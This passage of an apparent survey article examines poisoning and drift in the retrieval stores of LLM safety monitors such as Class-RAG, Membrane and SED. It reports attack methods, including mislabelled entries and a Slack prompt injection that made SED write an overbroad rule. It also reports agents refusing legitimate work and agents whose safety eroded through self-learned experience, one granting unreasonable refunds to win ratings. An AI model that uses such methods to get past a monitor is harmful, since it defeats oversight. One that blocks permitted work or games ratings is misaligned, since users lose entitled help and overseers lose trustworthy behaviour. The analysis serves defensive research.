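| Unsafe | 9,076 | 1,115 | 12.29% |

The classifier almost always followed false "unsafe" labels but mostly resisted false "safe" ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the safety training of Llama 3, the underlying model, which they think had memorised what unsafe content looks like. They did not test this explanation, for example by repeating the experiment on a model without safety training, but it fits the experiment's design. Class-RAG retrieves equal numbers of safe and unsafe entries, so both groups of prompts received the same mixture of equally wrong labels, and the difference probably comes from the model.

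If the pattern holds elsewhere, a corrupted store would cause false refusals much more easily than it would let harmful requests through. But 12.29% is still a lot of harmful requests to let through for a classifier that made almost no errors on these prompts before the change.

The test does not show what a few bad entries would do, because it changed all 7,050. An attacker would need full write access to do the same. All four retrieved examples were wrong every time and their explanations had been removed, so the classifier had no correct label or explanation that might have exposed the error. If an attacker added only a handful of entries, the genuine ones would still have their labels and explanations.

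Class-RAG's fixed mixture of labels gives some extra protection against added entries. The vote in the earlier example changed because safe entries displaced unsafe ones. In Class-RAG, a new entry labelled safe can displace only another safe entry, so the two nearest unsafe examples stay in the prompt. The attacker can make the safe examples look more like the request but cannot keep unsafe examples out of the prompt without changing or deleting existing entries.

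The classifier gets most of its help from very few examples. Chen and colleagues added outside entries to the store, then varied the number of examples retrieved. On I2P++, one of their outside datasets, average AUPRC rose from 0.303 with no examples to 0.632 with two (one safe and one unsafe), and then only to 0.721 with eight. Two well-chosen examples supplied nearly 80% of the gain, which suggests that two bad entries in their place could do considerable harm.

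Models that have had no special training to follow retrieved examples give mixed results. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave small language models examples of film reviews with the positive and negative labels reversed. The models' answers matched the reversed labels only about half the time (51.6% on one dataset and 52.6% on another), roughly as often as guessing would. The wrong labels therefore confused these models but did not control their answers. The paper also reports that the models never learned the reversed rule, but this is not evidence either way, because its measure counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible.

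*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found, by contrast, that all the models it tested could learn reversed labels from examples, including a swap of "hate" and "non-hate", and that they improved with more examples. How closely a model follows stored labels therefore varies with the model and the task. Class-RAG probably follows them relatively closely because it was trained to judge prompts with the help of retrieved examples.

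### Harmless text also moves verdicts

A verdict can change even when nothing in the added text is wrong. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five models as safety monitors: three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss. The study added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests. The passages were harmless, so a reliable monitor should have given the same verdict with and without them.

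On average, 10.9% of verdicts on requests changed, ranging from 3% to 24% across the five monitors. When the monitors judged answers from eight language models, 8.4% of verdicts changed. For requests, 72% of the changes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. The researchers had no true labels for the answers, so they checked 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were errors.

One passage caused most of the effect, and adding up to nine more made little further difference. Random passages also changed verdicts, though slightly fewer than relevant passages did for most monitors that judged answers. Telling the monitors to ignore the passages reduced the number of changes in several cases, but for four of the five monitors that judged requests, a larger share of the remaining changes were errors.

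The passages tended to push verdicts towards "safe". The researchers repeated the test on 1,569 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and about 14% of the verdicts changed. This time only a third of the changes were errors, because the passages often corrected a false refusal. The researchers suggest that the monitors associate informative, neutral prose with safe content, or default to "safe" when the context becomes complicated.

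Class-RAG showed the opposite tendency in the label-flip test, where it followed false "unsafe" labels more readily than false "safe" ones. The two findings are compatible because the added material was different. She and colleagues added ordinary, unlabelled prose to the text being judged. Entries in a store are labelled and kept separate from that text, so the 10.9% does not measure how often a harmless entry would change a verdict.

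The result still matters for measuring poisoning. If a researcher adds a bad entry and the verdict changes, the cause may be the false label or just the extra text. To tell which, the researcher also needs to test the monitor with a harmless, correctly labelled entry of similar length. Without that comparison, an experiment could easily overstate the effect of bad entries, especially on borderline cases.

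### When the rest of the system gets in the way

*PoisonedRAG* used a simple system that embedded each text whole and passed the nearest five directly to the model. Many working systems split long documents into short passages and add a reranker, a second model that reads each candidate alongside the question and reorders the list. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested how these steps affect several attacks. The figures are attack success rates in percent on Natural Questions with GPT-4o.

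| Attack | Simple retrieval | With splitting and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG* | 88.2 | 13.3 |
| RAG Paradox | 90.2 | 15.1 |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3 | 32.2 |
| Attack adapted to the full system | 92.8 | 92.2 |

Nie and colleagues explain the drop in two ways. Splitting can scatter the misleading content over several passages, so that no single passage resembles the question enough. Rerankers also give higher scores to passages that answer the question directly, which the older attacks did not aim for. But an attack adapted to both steps removed most of the protection, succeeding more than 70% of the time in every splitting arrangement they tried. This attack assumes access to models similar to those in the target system, or at least to the reranker's scores. An outsider who knows nothing about the system would presumably do worse.

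In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested an attack that works only if the system retrieves both documents in a pair. In a store of 67,941 posts from a computer security forum, the system retrieved both documents in 19 of 50 attacks (38%) when it searched by embeddings alone. With hybrid search, which also scores exact word matches, it never retrieved both.

An attack adapted to hybrid search then achieved an overall success rate of 20% to 44%. The paper's abstract compares this with the 38%, but the two figures measure different things. Thornton counts an attack as an overall success only if the system retrieves both documents for the target query and seldom retrieves them for ordinary queries. The original attack met that standard in 6% of cases under simple search. The adapted attack always met the looser standard of getting both documents retrieved. It also ran on a sample of only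 2,000 posts, where the bad documents competed with fewer others. The experiment shows that hybrid search stops attacks that weren't designed for it, but shows little about how well hybrid search protects against an attacker who prepares for it.

Thornton also reports 0% success on a store of Wikipedia articles, but the system retrieved the bad documents in all 25 attacks. The attacks counted as failures only because the documents also appeared for nearly all ordinary queries, which would make them easier to notice. In a monitor's store, an entry retrieved that often could distort many verdicts before anyone removed it.

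The contents of the store seem to matter. In a test of only three scenarios, Thornton added documents to a network security company's collection of 156,777 documents. The system retrieved none of the documents prepared for other stores, but those prepared for that collection came first or second every time. The language model matters too. With the bad documents already in the context, attacks succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios on GPT-5.3 and in 14 of 15 on Llama 4. Fifteen scenarios are too few to rank the models in between reliably, but the difference between these two is probably real.

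These obstacles protect monitors less than they protect question-answering systems. Most monitor entries are short and stored whole, so they don't need to be split. Some monitors have a step that resembles reranking. AgentAuditor reorders cases by scenario, risk and behaviour, and Membrane uses a critic to drop entries that do not apply. These steps check whether an entry is relevant to the case, so a real, relevant case with the wrong label would pass.

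### From answers to verdicts

The two conditions apply to monitors almost by definition, since an entry that never reaches the language model cannot influence it. The exceptions are systems that reorganise their stores. A bad general rule in SED can reach the agent without resembling the case, and merging can carry a mistake from an entry the monitor never retrieves into one it often retrieves.

The retrieval condition may be easier to meet in a monitor than in question answering. An attacker who wants a harmful request to pass already knows what the request will be, whereas someone planting a wrong answer has to predict what other people will ask. An attacker who wants the monitor to refuse other people's harmless requests still has to guess what those will be. Monitors also tend to retrieve few entries. Workerville's judges retrieve three each and Class-RAG retrieves four, so one bad entry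 is a third or a quarter of the evidence.

Success rates for persuasion carry over to monitors much less well. In question answering, the system tells the model to answer from the retrieved texts, which may be its only source for the fact. A monitor can examine the case itself, and its stored entries are about other cases. Zou and colleagues came closest to testing a monitor's verdict with fact-checking, in which the model decides whether the retrieved texts support a claim, refute it or leave it open. The model gave the attacker's chosen verdict 97% of the time in one version of the attack and 88% in another. But those texts were direct evidence about the claim, while a stored case is only an analogy, and a model can notice that the new case differs from it.

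Two other differences make a monitor look easier to attack. First, question-answering studies count only one particular wrong answer as a success, so confusing the model isn't enough. A monitor has only two verdicts, so any disturbance that pushes a borderline case across the threshold produces the wrong one. Second, a question-answering system would rarely give the attacker's chosen answer by accident, whereas every monitor already lets some harmful requests through. If 8 of 100 harmful requests passed before the attack and 12 passed afterwards, the attack success rate is 12%, but the bad entries account for a net increase of only four requests.

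## What happened when researchers poisoned the stores of safety monitors?

Two teams have each poisoned the store of a self-evolving safety system, and in both cases the main effect was excess blocking. Bad entries made Membrane refuse many more harmless requests, and a single attack led SED to write a rule that blocked legitimate work. Neither system let through noticeably more harm. But the tests were small, and neither team tested an attacker with full knowledge of the system.

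### Bad entries in Membrane

Choi and colleagues first let Membrane learn from 80 harmful HarmBench requests and their 80 harmless counterparts. They then ran two tests, adding bad entries at rates of 10% and 20%. In one test, the entries presented harmless requests as unsafe to cause false refusals, and in the other, they presented harmful requests as safe to let attacks through. The researchers added some of the bad entries through the normal learning process and others directly to the store.

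| Aim of the bad entries | Route and rate | Retrieval rate of bad entries | False refusal | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause false refusals | No poison | – | 10.8 | Not reported |
| Cause false refusals | Learning process, 10% | 3.3 | 10.8 | Not reported |
| Cause false refusals | Learning process, 20% | 7.5 | 15.4 | Not reported |
| Cause false refusals | Direct writing, 10% | 5.4 | 22.1 | Not reported |
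| Cause false refusals | Direct writing, 20% | 9.2 | 32.1 | Not reported |
| Let attacks through | No poison | – | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| Let attacks through | Learning process, 10% | 2.3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Let attacks through | Learning process, 20% | 5.6 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Let attacks through | Direct writing, 10% | 3.5 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Let attacks through | Direct writing, 20% | 6.7 | 7.5 | 2.1 |

Poison that went through the learning process had little effect. At the 20% rate, false refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4% in the first test, and attack success rose from 2.1% to 2.5% in the second. All four rates correspond to whole numbers out of 240 requests. If that was the sample size, one more harmful request succeeded (six instead of five), and there were 11 more false refusals (37 instead of 26), a rise that could plausibly be chance.

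The two unpoisoned stores also had different false refusal rates, 10.8% and 5.0%. This gap is larger than the effect of the poison that went through the learning process. Either the tests used different requests or the results vary between runs.

Writing entries directly into the store had a much clearer effect. At the 20% rate, Membrane refused 32.1% of harmless requests, about 51 more out of 240 than before. Attack success didn't rise. Choi and colleagues describe the damage as a denial of service confined to particular topics. It disappeared when they gave entries from unvetted sources less weight in the ranking.

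They attribute Membrane's resistance partly to how seldom it retrieved the bad entries. The retrieval rate never exceeded 7.5% for poison that went through the learning process or 9.2% for poison written directly to the store. The critic, the model that checks whether retrieved entries apply to the request, then removed 33% to 44% of the bad entries that were retrieved.

However, these retrieval rates cannot fully explain the damage. Choi and colleagues describe the rate for direct writing as a share of the sets of entries that Membrane retrieved, one set per request. On that reading, Membrane retrieved a bad entry for about 22 of the 240 requests in the worst case, yet refusals rose by 51. Even if all 22 requests became refusals, they would account for less than half of the increase.

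One possible reason is that the rate covers only the five most similar entries, while the critic examines 15 candidates, so bad entries ranked lower could have reached the guard without being counted. Another is that the rate counts individual entries rather than requests. With five entries per request, a 9.2% rate could then mean that bad entries affected up to 46% of requests. In either case, the low rates would understate how many requests were affected.

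The contents of the entries probably mattered more than how often Membrane retrieved them. At the 20% rate, direct writing raised retrieval only from 7.5% to 9.2%, but it raised false refusals by 21.3 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the learning process. Both kinds of entry had the same weight in the ranking. An attacker who writes entries directly can choose every word, but in the learning process, Membrane's own writer model composes them.

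In the second test, entries meant to let attacks through instead made Membrane refuse more harmless requests. The refusal rate rose from 5.0% to 9.2% at the higher dose of learned poison, which is about ten extra refusals, compared with one extra successful attack. Chance may also explain part of this. But every Membrane entry describes an attack and lists conditions for blocking it, so even an entry written to favor permission gives the guard something suspicious to compare the request with.

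### One real attack and a rule that was too broad

Noor and Jiang did not need false labels or access to the store. In their Slack attack, which tricked an agent into adding an outsider to a private channel, the mistake came when the synthesiser turned a correctly labelled run into a rule. Under a good rule, the agent would have ignored requests for membership changes that appeared in untrusted content. SED could instead write a rule that treated every membership change as unsafe, even one the user had asked for.

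To measure the effect, Noor and Jiang compared two versions of the store. The clean version held what SED had learned in normal operation, including one ordinary prompt injection. The poisoned version also held what SED had learned from the Slack episode. They froze each store and gave an agent running on Nemotron five legitimate tasks that involved inviting or adding people, plus four unrelated Slack tasks. They repeated this ten times for each version.

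The agent completed all 50 legitimate membership tasks with the clean store and 18 with the poisoned one. Each of the ten runs with the poisoned store included at least one refusal. The refusals came from the agent itself, not from a separate monitor. The agent's success rate on the unrelated tasks stayed at 100%.

With no stored rules, the original attack's injected instruction had succeeded in all six tasks where Noor and Jiang planted it, but it failed in all 60 attempts with the poisoned store. This is weaker evidence of intact security than it may seem, because a rule against adding people will also stop an injected instruction to add someone. The test doesn't show how well SED would have handled a different kind of attack after the poisoning.

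The size of the effect varied between batches. The agent completed 36% of the legitimate tasks in the first batch of ten runs and 52% in the second. Noor and Jiang give 95% confidence intervals of 24% to 50% and 38% to 65%, respectively. These are probably too narrow, because they treat the tasks as independent when all five tasks in a run depended on the same stored rules. The more reliable finding is that at least one legitimate task was refused in all 20 poisoned runs.

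Some of the variation came from the synthesiser. Of 25 rules that SED proposed in ten poisoned runs, 15 already distinguished correctly between users' requests and untrusted content, and the other ten were too broad. When Noor and Jiang repeated the experiment with gpt-oss-120b as the agent, it completed 44% of attempts at two tasks that it could do reliably with a clean store. In some cases the agent refused a legitimate request that resembled the attack even though the rule contained the correct exception.

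One poisoned episode produced the full effect, and further ones did not make the rule broader. As the agent went on to handle harmless tasks, its success on the affected ones recovered only to about 60–65%, and it still had trouble with requests to add several people at once. Part of this recovery may not be real, because one batch started at 52%. Noor and Jiang never saw SED delete the rule. SED's design makes a full recovery unlikely because it discards runs in which the agent refused, so it cannot learn from wrongful refusals.

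Five attempts to corrupt SED's learning process more directly all failed.

The attack fails against agents that resist the original injection, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 did, because SED then has nothing to learn from. This is real protection, but the evidence for it is thin because each model faced only 16 attempts. An agent that obeyed one injection in ten would resist 16 in a row almost a fifth of the time. Since a single success is enough, an attacker who can keep trying might succeed even if each attempt rarely works.

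Resistance also depends on the model's version. Le and colleagues used the earlier DeepSeek-V4-Flash as their agent, and without a defence it carried out 49% of the injected instructions in AgentDojo.

### Why is excess blocking easier to cause than missed harm?

The label-flip test on Class-RAG had a similar result, which Chen and colleagues attributed to the underlying model's safety training. That training may make the model less likely to follow an entry that labels harmful content safe, but offer less protection against one that labels harmless content harmful.

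Tests on task agents give some support for this. *MEMSAD* (2026) reports tests of AgentPoison, an attack that puts bad examples into an agent's memory. With a store of 1,000 entries, the agent retrieved the bad examples every time. They swayed GPT-2, which has no safety training, in 90% of cases, and the safety-trained GPT-4o mini in 20%. But GPT-2 is also a far older and weaker model, so differences other than safety training could explain the gap.

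Other evidence goes against the explanation, because it shows that safety training doesn't turn every disturbance into a refusal. When She and colleagues added harmless Wikipedia passages to harmful requests, the monitors missed 7.3 percentage points more of those requests on average. Llama Guard 4, a model trained specifically to classify unsafe content, was affected most. It changed 24% of its verdicts, and about nine in ten of those changes let through a request it had previously blocked. The asymmetry may be specific to stores whose entries carry labels or describe attacks.

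It is hard to tell how much safety training contributed in Membrane, but training alone could not have kept attack success near 2% on the usual mixture of plain requests and jailbreaks. Without its store, the guard let through about half of the harmful requests in that mixture.

However, the poisoning test probably used requests that were easier to recognise as harmful. Attack success was 2.1% before any poisoning, whereas the full system usually averaged 9% to 11% on HarmBench. The guard blocked 89.5% of the plainly harmful requests in XSTest, another benchmark, with no store at all. If the poisoning test consisted mostly of requests like those, the guard would have recognised most of them whatever the store contained. The result would then be weak evidence about jailbreaks, where the guard depends much more on its store.

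Choi and colleagues instead attribute the low attack success to retrieved entries being only advisory, since they enter the guard's prompt as context and cannot override its verdict. This plausibly explains why attacks rarely succeeded, but not why direct writing roughly tripled false refusals. Advisory entries should have as little effect on refusals as on approvals. The explanation works only if the guard is already biased towards blocking, so that a mild suggestion is enough to make it refuse but not to make it permit.

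It doesn't fit SED at all. SED presents its rules to the agent under a heading that calls them mandatory. The accompanying instructions say that a rule applies only within its stated scope and that the agent should still carry out harmless tasks, but Noor and Jiang's results suggest that these qualifications aren't enough when the scope is too broad.

SED's behaviour is easier to explain. It learns only from harmful runs, so none of its entries describe what the agent should allow. A bad rule can therefore add restrictions but can hardly remove any. To make SED miss harm, an attacker would have to delete a useful rule, weaken it or block its retrieval, and even then the agent would normally do no worse than it would with no rules.

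Storing only harmful examples also makes broad rules likely, even though the synthesiser is instructed to write specific rules and avoid broad categories. One bad addition to a Slack channel could lead to a rule against obeying untrusted messages or a rule against adding people. Nothing in the run shows the synthesiser that the second rule would block ordinary work. When Noor and Jiang supplied a matching harmless example, the agent refused fewer legitimate tasks.

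The same tendency appears in milder form without poisoning. Le and colleagues took 14 rules that SED had learned from 11 harmful episodes in AgentHarm and gave them to an agent doing harmless tasks. Its refusals rose from 0% to 5.1%. Noor and Jiang also point to OEP, an attack on agents that learn from their own work. The attacker supplies experiences that are correct in one setting but don't carry over to others, and the agents learn overly cautious rules from them. So the problem seems to come from generalising too far from a few cases, and it isn't confined to security rules.

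But one-sided storage cannot be the whole explanation, because Membrane and Class-RAG were also easier to push towards blocking than towards permitting. Membrane's entries list what to permit as well as what to block, and Class-RAG retrieves equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples.

For Membrane, the explanation may be how the guard combines entries. One good reason is usually enough to block a request. If a harmful request matches three accurate entries and an attacker adds a fourth that labels it safe, the guard still has three reasons to block it. A harmless request normally matches no accurate entry that justifies blocking, so a single bad entry that labels it harmful can be enough to block it.

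Nobody has tested this explanation, but researchers could do so by removing the accurate entries closest to a harmful request before adding the bad ones. If the explanation is right, attack success should rise sharply. If attack success stayed low, the guard's own training would be the better explanation. Class-RAG needs a separate explanation, because the label-flip test left no correct labels for the classifier to use. The three systems may well block too much for different reasons.

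None of these experiments shows that it is hard for an attacker to cause missed harm deliberately. Choi and colleagues excluded attackers who can write to the store, know the guard's prompt and design entries around the conditions for permitting a request. Such attackers probably have the best chance of getting harmful requests through. Noor and Jiang designed their main attack to cause refusals and made few direct attempts on SED.

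The researchers also used only one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for all of SED's learning components, and only one kind of task for the main experiment. A different synthesiser might write narrower rules or make a different mistake.

### An older version of the problem

Security researchers met a similar problem twenty years ago in systems that protected networks from worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. These systems examined suspicious traffic and automatically produced signatures, patterns that a filter could use to block new worms before anyone had studied them. Chung and Mok (2006) showed in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* that an attacker could manipulate such a system into producing signatures that blocked legitimate traffic, so that the defence itself caused a denial of service on the network it was supposed to protect. They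 called this an "allergy attack" because an immune system can also react to something harmless.

SED's failure closely resembles this. Both systems turn apparent attacks into blocking rules without human approval, and the attacker influences those rules by choosing what the system observes. They differ mainly in how the rule goes wrong. A signature generator looks for patterns in network traffic, while SED's synthesiser has to identify which part of a written record was harmful. SED could in principle produce the right rule from the same episode, and more than half of the rules it proposed were right.

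In a later paper, Chung and Mok argued that checking each new signature against a sample of normal traffic, and rejecting any that would block it, does not solve the problem of allergy attacks as long as normal traffic has certain common characteristics. They described two attacks that such a check cannot stop. Their argument concerns network traffic, but anyone who approves a monitor's new rules by testing them on a sample of harmless requests may face the same problem.

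They also proposed measuring the damage with a metric weighted by page rank, which scores web pages by the links between them. An overall false refusal rate is unweighted, so it can hide serious damage to one function. If requests to add people made up 2% of an agent's work, refusing 64% of them, as in Noor and Jiang's first batch, would raise the overall rate by only about 1.3 percentage points.

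The history of worm filters suggests that poisoning can cause missed attacks as well as excess blocking. Signature generators already had trouble with worms that changed form as they spread, and other researchers of the period found that attackers could make the generators miss worms altogether by feeding them misleading traffic.

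## How do verdicts shift as the store grows without an attacker?

A monitor that learns from experience uses its past verdicts, or entries made from them, as evidence for later verdicts. A small shift in its verdicts can therefore grow, even if everyone who adds to the store acts in good faith.

### Three cases and a moving boundary

Suppose every request has a harm score from 0 to 100, and the operator wants the monitor to block everything above 50. The store holds two entries, a safe one at 20 and an unsafe one at 80. The monitor gives each new case the label of the nearest entry, then stores the case with that label. The boundary between safe and unsafe verdicts therefore starts at 50, halfway between the two entries, where the operator wants it.

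| New case | Distance to nearest safe entry | Distance to nearest unsafe entry | Verdict | Boundary afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 35 | 25 | Unsafe | 37.5 |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | Unsafe | 30 |
| 31 | 11 | 9 | Unsafe | 25.5 |

The verdict on the case at 55 is correct, but storing it moves the boundary to 37.5, which causes the mistake at 40. That mistake causes the one at 31. The monitor now blocks everything above 25.5, including about half of what the operator wanted to allow.

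Now suppose a case at 45 comes first. It is closer to the safe entry, so the monitor allows it and the boundary rises to 62.5. When the case at 55 arrives, a safe entry is only 10 points away, so the monitor allows that too. The same three cases can also have the opposite effect in a different order. If they arrive as 31, 40 and 55, the monitor judges all of them safe and the boundary ends at 67.5. Courts that follow their own earlier decisions face a similar problem, known as path dependence.

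The example exaggerates the problem, because real stores have many more entries and a language model doesn't simply copy the nearest label. But it suggests that drift should be worst on kinds of request for which the store has few examples. The boundary has the most room to move there, since it can only move within the gap between the closest safe and unsafe entries.

### Five causes of drift

A store that keeps only one kind of case can distort verdicts even if every label is correct. Suppose a perfect reviewer labels each case but the monitor stores only the unsafe ones. The case at 55 moves the boundary to 37.5 as before. The monitor then blocks the case at 40. The reviewer marks it safe, but the monitor discards it, so the boundary stays at 37.5. As more cases arrive from just above 50, the boundary falls towards 35 and never rises again. SED has this weakness because it stores only harmful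 runs. When Choi and colleagues removed the paired conditions from the full version of Membrane, false refusals on AgentHarm rose from 6.3% to 20.5%, while attack success fell from 25.9% to 19.4%.

A monitor can also learn from its own errors, as in the table. If a reviewer had corrected the verdict at 40 and the monitor had stored the correction, the boundary would have settled at 47.5. Without corrections, the boundary can move anywhere between the two original entries.

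Turning entries into broader rules can change many verdicts at once. Suppose the monitor replaces its unsafe entries at 55 and 80 with a rule to block everything above 40. It will wrongly block every case between 40 and 50, including kinds that nobody has judged. SED generalises families of related rules in this way. Le and colleagues designed the broader rule to apply on its own so that it catches attacks that none of the specific rules cover, but it may also catch harmless requests outside those rules.

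New entries can also crowd older ones out of retrieval. Suppose the monitor decides by majority vote of the three nearest entries, and the store has safe entries at 20 and 40 and unsafe ones at 55 and 80. For a case at 45, the nearest three are 40, 55 and 20, so the monitor allows it. Adding a correctly labelled unsafe entry at 56 pushes out the entry at 20, and the monitor now blocks the same case. SED's limit of two rules from any one family is meant to prevent this. The limit makes the rules more varied, but it cannot bring in an example of what to allow, because all the rules come from harmful runs.

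Finally, entries can become outdated when the policy changes. If the operator decides to allow everything up to 60, the unsafe entry at 55 becomes wrong, although it was right when the monitor stored it. None of the published tests of Membrane or SED changed the policy partway through, so the evidence comes from task agents. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that was asked to confirm a postal address and used an old postcode from its memory, even though the email thread in front of it contained a correction.

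### Membrane's verdicts on live traffic

Choi and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of a monitor that learns while in use. They warmed up Membrane on five jailbreak methods, then sent it a stream of requests that used a held-out sixth. Each stream had 320 harmful and 320 harmless requests for HarmBench, or 176 of each for AgentHarm. Membrane judged every request before learning from it, and no request appeared twice. The researchers ran the streams in several random orders and compared Membrane's verdicts near the end with those of a copy whose store stayed frozen.

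Choi and colleagues summarised the results with a measure called F1. F1 is usually the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but they define it as the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests that the monitor blocks (*b*) and the share of harmless requests that it allows (*a*), so F1 = 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two rates, so a monitor that blocks everything or allows everything scores zero.

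These are the results on AgentHarm in percent, with the frozen store first and the growing store second.

| Jailbreak method left out of the warm-up | Attack success | False refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated refinement (PAIR) | 42.0 → 23.2 | 4.0 → 10.7 | 72.3 → 82.6 |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 73.9 → 34.5 | 5.1 → 17.0 | 41.0 → 73.2 |
| Branching search (TAP) | 27.8 → 14.3 | 9.1 → 15.1 | 80.5 → 85.3 |
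| Nested instructions (ReNeLLM) | 31.2 → 1.8 | 7.4 → 13.0 | 78.9 → 92.3 |
| Scrambled characters (FlipAttack) | 33.0 → 6.5 | 8.0 → 17.6 | 77.6 → 87.6 |
| Self-adapting attacks (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 53.4 → 39.9 | 4.5 → 9.4 | 62.6 → 72.3 |

Across both benchmarks, F1 improved by more than the margin of error on 11 of the 12 streams and barely changed on the other, PAIR on HarmBench. Attack success fell on all 12 streams, but false refusals rose on 11 of them. The average false refusal rate rose slightly on HarmBench, from 3.4% to 4.5%, and more than doubled on AgentHarm, from 6.4% to 13.8%.

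Choi and colleagues reply that F1 already accounts for the extra refusals. They also argue that Membrane started out too permissive because its warm-up was short, and that live learning moved it towards the balance it reaches after a full warm-up. That explanation fits the HarmBench results well, where false refusals averaged 4.5% at the end of the streams and 4.3% after a full warm-up. It fits AgentHarm less well, because false refusals there ended above the full warm-up figure for all six jailbreak methods, averaging 13.8% against 10.1%. Attack success was also lower than after a full warm-up for five of the six, so Membrane had mostly moved past that balance towards more blocking.

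Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. F1 gives equal weight to the two rates, but most real traffic is harmless. Suppose 100 of an operator's 10,000 requests are harmful, and the rates change as they did for the persuasion attack. The monitor would stop about 39 more attacks and refuse about 1,180 more harmless requests, or about 30 for every extra attack stopped. The number of extra refusals would probably be lower in practice, because this calculation assumes that ordinary requests are as easy to mistake for attacks as the harmless requests that the benchmark pairs with harmful tasks.

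Wrong labels probably explain little of the change on HarmBench. When the researchers replaced the reviewer model's verdicts with the true ones, F1 at the end of a stream changed by at most 1.6 points. This result doesn't show how much labelling errors contributed on AgentHarm, where false refusals rose most.

It is also unclear whether false refusals would have kept rising, because the AgentHarm streams ended after 352 requests. In a separate test on HarmBench, most of the benefit came early. Warming up on seven harmful requests and their harmless counterparts raised F1 by about 20 points, while 80 pairs raised it by 32.6. If the benefit levels off before false refusals do, later entries will bring less benefit per added false refusal than early ones.

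### SED learning from harmless runs

SED can drift because its judge sometimes flags harmless runs, and these false alarms then become rules. Noor and Jiang call this self-poisoning. The judge wrongly flagged a legitimate update to a field and, in a test of how long a bad rule lasts, some ordinary invitations.

The finding is qualitative, and the problem did not appear in the main test, where the clean store caused no refusals. But even a low error rate could matter in heavy use. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless run in 500 and the agent handled 1,000 such runs a day, SED would receive two false episodes daily and could write up to three rules from each. Some of these rules would duplicate or merge with existing ones, but SED would learn nothing from the wrongful refusals that the rest caused.

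Le and colleagues report more reassuring results, but their tests cover only one set of tasks at a time. On two prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, an agent with SED completed as many harmless tasks as one with no defence. On AgentHarm, its score on harmless tasks fell only from 67.3% to 63.1%. SED started each benchmark with an empty store and carried nothing over to the next, so the results don't show what happens over months of mixed work. Self-poisoning was also impossible on AgentDojo because the tests used its answer key.

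### What happens to task agents as their memories grow

Researchers have studied growing stores for longer in task agents, which save past work to help with later tasks, than in safety monitors. These studies show how models use stored experience, but most do not measure safety verdicts.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. The paper calls this experience-following. It helps when the stored output is right, but when it is wrong, the agent may copy the mistake and store it again. The paper compared a fixed store with three ways of adding examples to it. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

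| What the agent adds to its store | Health records | Driving | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model judges successful | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks whose output matches the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing for two of the three agents, while strict selection helped all of them. The researchers confirmed that errors were spreading in the driving agent by replacing the outputs it retrieved with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, and when the agent stored everything, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions widened over time.

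The network intrusion agent is most like a monitor, because it classifies traffic by type of attack. It also changed least, and storing everything hardly hurt it. Deleting entries with a poor record cut its accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% when an unreliable language model judged that record, but raised it from 63.3% to 67.7% when the judgment was based on correct answers. So a monitor that uses its own verdicts to decide which entries to delete could make drift worse.

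Even correct and harmless experience can make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models learn only from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful ones. The attack success rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. On BrowserART, a set of harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

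The researchers attribute this to the kind of experience the agents stored, which showed how to complete tasks but never when to refuse. They ruled out the longer prompt as the main cause. In a second set of runs, the attack success rate against GPT-4o on BrowserART rose from 37% to 51% with stored experience, but only to 38% when instructions of the same length replaced it. Retrieving more harmless entries at a time also made the agent less safe.

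Part of the rise may come from the agent becoming more competent. Attack success counts the harmful tasks an agent completes, so an agent that gets better at its job will also score worse on safety. Zhao and colleagues found that some cases that turned from safe to unsafe had previously failed only because the output was badly formatted. These were 5% of the cases that turned unsafe for GPT-4o on BrowserART, but 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the household benchmark. A monitor doesn't perform the tasks it judges, so this part of the effect should not apply to monitors.

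Competence is a less likely explanation for the results in *Your Agent May Misevolve* by Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), because the agent had been refusing outright. "Misevolution" is their name for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and stored the strategies it learned. Its refusal rate on requests for harmful code then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and attack success rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

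Drift can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every 10 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. In the preceding rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The test used one model and ten queries, so it shows a single event can have this effect, but not how often. A monitor that learns from user ratings would have a similar weakness, because users tend to like being allowed to do things.

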